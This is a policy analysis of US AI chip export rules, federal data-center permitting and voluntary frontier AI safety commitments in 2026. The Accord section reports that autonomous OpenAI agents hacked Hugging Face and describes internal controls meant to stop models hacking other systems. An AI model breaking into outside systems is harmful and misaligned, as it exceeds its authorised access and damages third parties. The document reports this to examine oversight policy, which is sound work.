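At the end of August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data center revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Sales then rose quickly. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the third quarter, all of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200.

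Bloomberg's $2.4 billion figure is for sales, not duty paid. If the customs value equaled the sale price, a 25% tariff would have raised about $600 million. That is 80 times the most that the H20 arrangement could have raised in the autumn of 2025, but less than 0.1% of annual federal spending. If the chips were all H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the sales would amount to 80,000 chips.

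On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. Jensen Huang had stepped down as chief executive days earlier, after reports of a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of helping China obtain restricted chips. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia itself decided to stop the sales. BIS had not withdrawn the January policy, and exporters could still apply under it in early December.

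### Dependence and computing power

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the administration's reasoning in July 2025, when the chip in question was the H20. He applied the lock-in argument to China, telling CNBC that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology while withholding its best chips. Huang made a related commercial argument in April 2026, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

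DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips gives Lutnick's argument some support. But the argument was for selling weak chips. Lutnick had described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, while the administration was applying his argument to the H200, a strong chip one generation behind the best.

Critics reply that China's greatest shortage is computing power and that every H200 adds to its supply. Whether they are right depends on what the Chinese buyer would have done without the chip. The sale mostly takes business from Huawei if the buyer would otherwise have bought a Huawei chip, but it increases China's total computing power if Huawei had none to spare.

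The second case fits 2026 better. Huawei could not meet demand in China, so when customers bought H200s, other Chinese buyers could take the Huawei chips they would have used. The assumed 80,000 H200s would equal more than a third of Huawei's average quarterly output, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the year. The H200s kept in Hong Kong without power would add nothing until someone moved them or found electricity for them.

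Beijing's import licenses further weaken the argument that chip sales will keep China dependent on American chips. Chinese officials can decide how many to admit, and where, so they could use them to fill gaps while protecting Huawei's market. The 25% tariff also works against dependence, because Nvidia must either absorb the cost or charge Chinese customers more, and higher prices make Huawei's chips relatively cheaper.

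Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency while the sales were legal. The administration could answer that refusing to sell would only strengthen Beijing's resolve to do without American chips, and that may be true. But Chinese dependence on those chips would give Washington leverage only if it were prepared to stop the sales, and collecting a quarter of their value gives it a reason not to.

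### The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress first tried to limit these sales through the GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A month later, BIS put a similar idea into the January rule as the condition on American supply, though BIS can drop that condition without asking Congress.

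The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further by giving Congress a role in individual licensing decisions. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on December 18, 2025, ten days after the H200 announcement, according to U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2025). Banks introduced a Senate version in April 2026. The Senate bill has two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026).

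The AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill, copies the procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The Commerce Department would have to send each proposed license to Congress, which would have 30 days to block it by enacting a joint resolution. The department would also have to certify that the exports would not reduce the supply of chips for American customers. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, the bill would also cancel existing licenses for countries of concern and exempt trusted American companies from the license requirement if they met standards for security, ownership and audits.

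Congress has never blocked an arms sale through the arms sales procedure, and a president can veto a resolution that tries to. Applied to chips, the procedure would probably, in practice, make officials explain a license to Congress before the chips left. That would still be a change, since the public learned about the H200 policy from a presidential announcement and little about the individual licenses.

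The version that negotiators agreed on for the fiscal 2027 defense bill includes a flat ban, which would be harder for an administration to get around. According to Faisal, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Licenses for other advanced chips, presumably including the H200, would go through the 30-day review.

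The bill gathered support over several months. It was included in the Senate's defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026), and Beijing soon denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). After Huang's resignation in November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus for limits was developing in Congress (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed. It was the first sign of his support, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

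Scott's committee questioned Huang the same day. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against his bill. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear at his own hearing, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026).

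Two other measures are set to be added to the defense bill. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. As of December 5, 2026, Congress had not passed the bill, so the January rule and the tariff still governed chip sales to China.

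## Federal land and permits at home, and safety commitments by developers

Companies can install AI chips in the United States without an export license, so BIS cannot use licenses to set terms for data centers at home. But the federal government has other things that builders want, including land, permits and loans. On January 14, 2025, President Biden offered federal land in return for a long list of commitments, including cooperation with government evaluations of the AI models at the site. BIS left this kind of safety condition out of the AI Diffusion Framework, which it published the next day. President Trump revoked the offer six months later and sped up permitting without setting any conditions on models. Six AI companies voluntarily accepted safety commitments in September 2026.

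### Biden's terms for federal land

Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find at least three sites, if possible, for "frontier" data centers, meaning those powerful enough to develop a model close to the best of its time. Companies would compete for the leases, and the departments would announce the winners by June 30, 2025. The order set targets of January 1, 2026 for starting construction and the end of 2027 for full operation.

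Biden did not offer a discount. The winners would pay fair market value for the land, as well as the cost of environmental reviews, new transmission lines and eventually decommissioning the site. The attraction was a site that officials had picked for its suitable terrain, nearby high-voltage lines and few legal restrictions. In return, a company would accept these terms:

| Subject | What the company had to do | Form |
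|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to cooperate on evaluating models developed, run or stored at the site | Lease term |
| Site security | Follow cyber, physical and supply-chain standards that protected model weights, among other things | Lease term |
| Investors | Report who was financing the data center and its models; limit the role of anyone the secretaries objected to on national security grounds | Lease term |
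| Government use | Help assess the models' effects on national security; offer the government access at market rates or better | Lease term |
| Clean power | Secure enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour | Lease term |
| Chips | Buy an appropriate share of American-made advanced chips, or follow an approved plan for starting to use them | Lease term |
| Small companies | Plan to offer spare computing power to startups | Lease term |
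| Labor | Present plans for prevailing wages, registered apprentices and a project labor agreement | Factor in choosing winners |

The evaluation term required a company to cooperate in assessing its models' risks, but not to pass a test or delay a release. The duty fell on whoever owned or operated the data center. If a cloud company leased the land and rented the finished building to a separate AI developer, the cloud company would have signed the agreement, and the developer might have had no direct duty to cooperate. Biden told the secretaries to impose these terms only as far as their legal authority and the public interest allowed, which gave them room to soften any term.

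The security term would have imposed standards on federal sites, roughly as the framework's guidelines did on validated data centers. The Commerce Department was to choose the standards through the AI Safety Institute and its parent agency, NIST.

The clean power requirement was probably the most demanding term. Companies had to match their consumption with clean power hour by hour, so surplus solar power at noon could not offset power used at midnight. A gas plant counted as clean only if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide and stored it permanently. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) said his approach would speed the move to clean energy without imposing "any new costs on American families".

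### Trump's terms for faster permits

President Trump revoked Biden's order in a single sentence of Executive Order 14318, on July 23, 2025. He did not replace the lease terms. According to the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a data center, or a related project such as a power plant or chip factory, qualifies for federal help if it meets any one of four tests:

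- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million;
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand;
- it protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, enough to run about 71,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Every such project therefore passes the second test automatically, so the $500 million test matters mainly for factories and power plants. Biden had required companies on federal land to guard against national security risks. Under Trump's order, protecting national security is only one way to qualify for help, and a project that qualifies by its size doesn't have to show that it protects national security.

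Qualifying projects can get loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to purchase a project's output. They can also get shorter environmental reviews. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of a major federal action before taking it. Trump told officials to define new categories of work that normally need no full study. He also told them to presume that when federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, the government doesn't have enough control over the project to require a study. Under that presumption, a $49 billion federal loan for a $100 billion campus would not by itself trigger a review, although a federal lease for the campus still might.

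Other parts of the order save time by handling many projects at once. Officials will hold a single consultation on endangered species for ten years of common construction work, and consider one nationwide permit for building in wetlands and streams. The Environmental Protection Agency must also look for contaminated industrial land that data centers could reuse.

Trump's order set no conditions on model testing, model weights, wages or clean power. The energy sources he listed for support include gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal, but not wind or solar. The order does have two security limits. Financial support must be consistent with protecting national security, and leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations", which sounds more like protecting the base than a tenant's model weights. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal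 Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) gives the purpose of the order as a "rapid and efficient buildout".

### The Energy Department sites

The Department of Energy chose four sites the day after Trump signed the order: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. Trump had already revoked Biden's lease terms, so they never applied to these sites.

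The Department of Energy promoted two locations in Oak Ridge in October 2025 and asked companies for proposals. By August 2026 it was not accepting those proposals and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

Savannah River got further. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, chose the engineering company Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes a planned data center that would generate 2 gigawatts of its own power, twice the capacity of the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

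The department announced the Paducah project a week later. Tamborrino (2026) puts the cost at $100 billion in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes the project as a data center and gas complex. Under Biden's order, the gas plants would have counted toward the power requirement only if they captured nearly all of their carbon dioxide.

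These dates offer little evidence that Biden's conditions were the main obstacle to building quickly. He had aimed for construction to start by January 1, 2026. More than six months after that date, with no such conditions, the department was only beginning to negotiate a lease at Savannah River. But his schedule was very ambitious, and his own officials might have missed it by more.

Officials can still put security or evaluation terms into an individual lease, but Trump's order does not require them to. One of the sites, Savannah River, handles material for nuclear weapons and already has armed guards and controlled entry. These would help keep intruders away from the servers but would not stop someone from copying model weights over a network.

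### CAISI and voluntary reviews

Under Biden's order, the AI Safety Institute was to help choose the security standards for federal sites, sign the evaluation agreements, and develop security guidelines for training and running frontier models there. It lost these roles when Trump revoked the order. The institute, now called CAISI, still evaluates models, but American developers work with it voluntarily. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists these partnerships among the existing "building blocks" of a frontier safety system.

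This differs from Biden's arrangement only when a developer refuses to cooperate. Under Biden's arrangement, a developer that refused to cooperate with an evaluation on a federal site would have breached its lease, or at least an agreement that the lease required. Developers can end a voluntary partnership with CAISI without breaching a lease, and CAISI cannot make them continue.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a second voluntary arrangement, under which developers could give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch. If the agencies found a serious danger during the 30-day review, they would have to persuade the developer to wait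 or rely on another law. The administration did have other powers, and it used them that same month to restrict foreigners' access to an Anthropic model.

Officials discussed the details with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the resulting framework stayed private and that smaller developers objected. In September a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the government should develop such a framework in the open.

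As with the Gulf chip agreements, officials could keep the sensitive details secret, in this case how they test a model for hacking skills, and still publish who takes part, what a developer must hand over, and what happens when a test goes badly. Smaller companies need this information more than large ones because not all of them were present when officials explained it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

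The next commitments followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. In one, autonomous OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The hack led to a class action against OpenAI. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it also set off a new push for safety measures.

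Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought of the accord while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. He circulated a draft before a White House lunch on September 29, 2026, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico. President Trump signed the accord that day with leaders of Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

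The one-page Accord commits each company to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and keep models from hacking other systems.
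2. **An internal team** to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** to assess whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board** to oversee the other three and receive their reports.

These are real safety conditions, and in some ways they go further than Biden's. The Accord covers a company's frontier models wherever it trains them, while Biden's evaluation term covered only models with some connection to a federal site. The Accord also requires the company to act on problems as well as cooperate in looking for them.

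The checking is weaker. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. A company that planned to test its models for hacking skills once a year could pass an audit by doing so, even if its models were gaining new skills every month. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own directors. Independent directors can be a real check, particularly if they fear lawsuits, but they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, not the public.

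President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball found that officials had announced no way to enforce them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the Accord leaves room for future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg used nearly the same words. David Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

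The signed text had no timetable. A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force took up the job of setting one. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that it had adopted its charter. It also told AI companies to report incidents, with the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 its members met the signatories, with SpaceX, xAI's owner, in xAI's place. They agreed on these dates:

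| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

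A company can meet the deadline for an auditor by signing a contract. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditor has no deadline to finish. The companies don't have to adopt their minimum standards until a month after they hire the auditors, so an auditor who started work in December might have little to measure the controls against. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum. The companies promised only to "aim" for the date of the board meeting, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

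Still, dates make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing. By February 2027, reporters and members of Congress can ask each of the six for the name of its auditor and a copy of its standards. Consumer protection law might also help enforce the promises, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices. But Duball noticed that President Trump left out the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

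### What a company would lose by breaking its promises

No published rule makes a chip license, federal site, permit or export designation depend on the Accord. The table shows what each depends on.

| What the government provides | What the published terms depend on | Role of developers' safety commitments |
|---|---|---|
| License to sell H200-class chips to China | Chip performance, supply, sales volume, users and laboratory tests of the chips | None |
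| License-free chips in the UAE | A place on BIS's list of approved companies | None |
| Export program designation | A full package, American content and ownership, national security and cybersecurity | None required, though officials may consider other ways of reducing risk |
| Faster permits and federal loans | Investment, power demand, national security value or a secretary's designation | None |
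| Energy Department site | Terms that the department negotiates for each lease | None required by Trump's order |

The government wrote all of these terms before September 29, 2026, so they could not be expected to mention the Accord. But a later decision shows that signing it was not a condition of designation for the export program. On November 16, seven weeks after Microsoft declined to sign, the Commerce Department designated a Microsoft-led consortium.

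The other publicly named consortium leaders include IBM, Salesforce, Snowflake and Palo Alto Networks, and none of them signed either. Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, so one of the six signatories could still be among the rest. The overlap may be small because the Accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, while consortium leaders assemble packages that may contain another company's model. A buyer could therefore get a model from a developer that has promised an outside audit, or from one that has not. A Salesforce customer, for example, could build on OpenAI's models, which the Accord covers, or on Salesforce's own xGen models, which it does not.

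The list of companies that can receive chips in the UAE without a license shows a similar mismatch. Of the eight American companies on it, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord, and Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle did not. Anthropic and Nvidia signed but are not on the list. BIS drew up the list in July and could now ask companies that want to be added to make the same promises, but it has not announced any such requirement.

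Officials have enough discretion to punish a broken promise informally. Commerce can withhold its help from a designated consortium, and BIS can refuse an H200 license even when the exporter meets every condition. A company might keep its promises to stay on good terms with officials. But it cannot predict which breach would lead BIS to refuse it a license, and officials could overlook a breach without explaining why.

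### Should land and permits carry safety terms?

The White House argues that leaving such terms out gets data centers built faster. Data centers need power, permits and years of construction, and each new condition is one more thing for officials to negotiate or opponents to challenge in court. Simple thresholds, such as 100 megawatts or $500 million, are also quick to apply. Officials who can assess wetland damage usually have no training in assessing AI models and would have to wait for another agency to do it.

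Speed is a strong argument against some of Biden's terms, but a much weaker one against the evaluation and security terms. Matching a gigawatt of demand with new clean power in every hour of the year could easily delay a project, and so could waiting for American factories to make enough chips. But lawyers can draft an evaluation agreement during construction, and CAISI cannot test a model at the site until there are servers to run it. Security standards add time and expense, but less if the company knows them before it designs the building. Trump could have kept the evaluation and security terms and dropped the rest.

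A more serious objection is that the terms would reach too few developers. Biden's order might have covered six sites or a few more, and a developer that disliked the terms could have trained its models on private land. A model poses the same risks whether its data center is on federal or private land, and a general law would treat all developers alike.

Congress was not close to passing federal legislation, however. Duball reported that President Trump still opposed it and that lawmakers were at an impasse. Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals from an earlier House task force on AI. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. For the time being, terms in leases and loan agreements were one of the few ways to make a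 safety promise enforceable without a new law.

Officials could also abuse such terms. Basu calls Amodei, who has argued for slowing AI development, a "MAGA bogeyman", and a vague safety clause would let an unfriendly secretary hold up Anthropic's lease while approving a competitor's. Clear, published duties would reduce that danger. Penalties smaller than ending a lease would also reduce it, since officials are unlikely to end the lease on a $100 billion campus over a late audit.

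Safety terms seem to fit better in federal loans than in permits. A developer that objected could decline the loan, fund the project privately and still get its permits as fast as anyone else. One that accepted would have to give the government an outside audit by a set date, and the government could withhold the next loan payment until the audit was finished.

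## The November 2026 rule on remote access and five more countries

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department named its first 33 export consortia and released a rule that tightened the chip controls in two ways. Companies now need a license to supply a data center outside the United States that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one to ship AI chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect on November 19 and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework.

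BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS also said in the announcement that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology, so officials saw no conflict between the rule and the export program. But the rule adds a license application for a consortium selling chips to a Malaysian company, and so makes the priority Commerce offers in the licensing queue more valuable to consortia.

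### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. Its November 2026 rule mostly left that position in place and controlled the chips instead. Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced chips, reexports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The same applies if the data center provides it to a subsidiary of such a company. The data center can be in any foreign country, including Japan or Germany.

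"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The limit is equivalent to 200 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, at 60,000 TPP each, which fit in three standard racks. This is far below the scale of frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that the framework used to define the most advanced models. But BIS wanted to limit running advanced models as well as training them, and a company can run a model on a much smaller cluster than it needed to train it.

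**Linked data centers.** An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among linked data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a company rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but if the two are linked, the total of 12.6 million exceeds the limit.

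**Later changes of use.** A data center in Norway might buy 5,000 H100s for European customers and sign up a large Chinese customer two years later. US export rules treat a new use of a controlled item within a foreign country as a transfer, so the operator would need a license even though the chips had not moved. This applies even if the operator bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export. Without such a provision, a data center could avoid the license requirement by waiting until the chips arrived before looking for Chinese customers.

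**Existing services.** Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. If they continue without one after February 17, 2027, they "face future export restrictions". That gives an operator that needs new chips every year good reason to comply, but it matters less to one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

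BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applied in January 2026 to sales of chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. The difference makes some sense, since an operator can cut off a customer that breaks its promises but cannot take back a chip that the customer owns. How much computing power Chinese companies lose under the rule will depend on how many licenses BIS grants.

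BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social media app, because it did not consider them the same kind of threat. The exemption spares ordinary business but is difficult to police, because the chips that run these systems can also train a language model. An operator would need to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is, and many cloud companies avoid looking that closely at their customers' work.

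### The five countries and the exclusion for American companies

The second license requirement depends on where the chips go. It covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent therefore needs a license that it did not need before, and BIS can attach security conditions to that license.

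US-based companies and their foreign subsidiaries can still receive chips in the five countries without a license, but the exporter has to report the shipments, every month according to Stan. A Singaporean bank that wants 500 H100s to detect fraud therefore needs a license, while an American startup in Singapore does not.

This exclusion can be defended on security grounds. US courts can reach an American company's executives and assets, and a large cloud company would risk its whole business by letting chips be diverted to China. The monthly reports should also give BIS a record of how many chips American companies have in each country. The exclusion doesn't apply to the remote access requirement, so Microsoft would still need a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company.

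The terms of the exclusion fit a commercial purpose better, though. A company qualifies if its headquarters are in the United States, regardless of its physical security or customer records, so a French or Japanese cloud company with excellent security does not. The framework would have let companies from both countries build data centers in Malaysia under a single approval if they met its security standards. Under the new rule, they have to apply for licenses in five markets where their American competitors do not, and their customers may not want to wait.

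Being American is also a weak guarantee against diversion. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) believe that more diverted chips pass through the United States than through any other country. They do not accuse the large American cloud companies of smuggling, and those companies are probably among the safest owners of chips. But BIS could have exempted them by name, as it did in the UAE in July 2026, or exempted any company from a friendly country that met a published standard. Exempting every American company is broader than security requires and favors American market share.

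### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS has now removed most of the framework from the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Part of the AI Diffusion Framework | Status since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|
| License requirement for every country | Removed; the country requirements of 2023 apply again, along with the five new ones |
| Country caps on licensed chips | Removed along with the worldwide requirement |
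| Export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models | Removed |
| License exceptions | Several removed; BIS kept the one for companies that develop, manufacture or store chips |
| US jurisdiction over foreign-made AI chips going to any country | Kept |

The last row matters because the Trump administration's control on remote access probably depends on a part of the Biden rule that the administration was rescinding. The framework had extended the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign-made AI chips wherever they went. Without that extension, BIS might have struggled to claim authority over a chip that went from Taiwan to Norway without entering the United States.

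The new rule formally ends the control on model weights, which had already ended in practice in May 2025. BIS justifies the rule partly by the danger of "algorithmic theft" and lists cyber-espionage and weapons of mass destruction among the uses of advanced models that worry it. Stolen weights would give a Chinese company a finished model without the computing power needed to train it, but the rule does not replace the old control with another specific export control.

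For most Gulf buyers, the restored country requirements change the legal basis for licensing more than the practice. Exports to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait needed licenses under the 2023 rules and still do. Qatar's late-November agreement with the Commerce Department does not remove that requirement, and BIS can put security terms into each license. The UAE is different because BIS gave approved recipients there license-free access in July 2026.

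The remote access requirement changes more in the Gulf. Chinese companies could previously rent chips there unless BIS's controls on military and weapons uses, or its private terms with G42, prevented it. Now a Gulf data center appears to need a license to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. That should include G42, because its license-free access covers only the delivery of chips to the UAE, and BIS controls their use separately. The requirement closes one of the largest gaps in the Gulf agreements, at least on paper.

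### Evidence that chips reached China

Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That would be almost 1.1 million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, the figure for an H100, or about 750,000 at 2 kilowatts each, which is more realistic for newer chips. Either number would be in the same range as Huawei's total output for 2026, and about ten times the number of H200s that Nvidia may have legally sold to China in the third quarter.

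Much of their evidence is private, but they also use public trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. A Taiwanese server that travels to China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia.

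This shows that many servers reach China through other countries, which can be legal. The statistics also cover ordinary servers that need no license. To separate out the AI servers, Nanos and colleagues divide the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian trade by the number of units. The average is $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, a typical price for a server full of AI chips and far too high for an ordinary one. They estimate the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

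The price is good evidence that AI servers are passing through the two countries, though it does not show who shipped them or whether a particular shipment had a license. It also supports only part of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers. If each held eight chips, that would be 220,000 chips, drawing 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years, other routes or the firm's private sources. Nanos and colleagues call their public sources "infallible", which is too strong for customs data. But even the smaller figure would mean smuggling on a large scale, and Jensen Huang confirmed in Senate testimony that some smuggling was taking place.

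The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. According to Stan, US officials suspect it of passing some of them to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed executive with personal ties to Huang helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to a headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, those ties enabled more than $7 billion in sales to China.

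These are allegations in the press and suspicions among officials. None of the three accounts reports a finding by a court or by BIS that Megaspeed broke the law. The company would have needed a license to move the chips to China, but keeping them in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese companies was generally legal until November 2026, unless it knew of a military or weapons use.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing, since BIS released the rule within days of Huang's resignation. But The Information describes the rule as "long-awaited" and reports that Commerce was already finalizing it and that it could help the department answer its critics. Officials had known about remote access for years, independently of the Megaspeed case.

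### Enforcement and location checks

BIS relies first on exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories, which must investigate their customers and anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers. This should work fairly well with a large cloud company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it will work less well with a small operator whose customer is a new Singaporean company funded by Chinese money.

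Enforcing the remote access requirement is also harder than counting racks, because officials need contracts, payment records and usage logs from data centers in many countries. A service just over the threshold could occupy three racks in a building that holds hundreds. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether BIS has the capacity for this, as well as the choice of countries. BIS will have to process the new license applications at the same time, probably in a rush before February 17.

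The administration hopes that foreign governments will help prevent evasion. It warns in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export rules. Singapore, which depends heavily on trade, has strong reasons to take this threat seriously. The threat is less credible against a country that Washington needs for other purposes, and the rule sets no test for when a government has tolerated too much evasion.

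Location checks, which time a chip's reply to a trusted server, could spare inspectors the task of confirming where a chip is. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its request, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. That rules out mainland China. A single slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because network traffic can also cause delays, but consistently slow replies would justify an inspection.

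BIS left location checks out of the November rule's main requirements, though the framework and the AI Action Plan had both suggested them. They would be most useful against the physical smuggling that Nanos and colleagues describe, since a server moved from Malaysia to China would stop responding on time. They would not detect a company in Beijing using a chip that stays in Malaysia. BIS needs customer records for that, so location checks could support the new rule but not replace it.

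### Objections from industry

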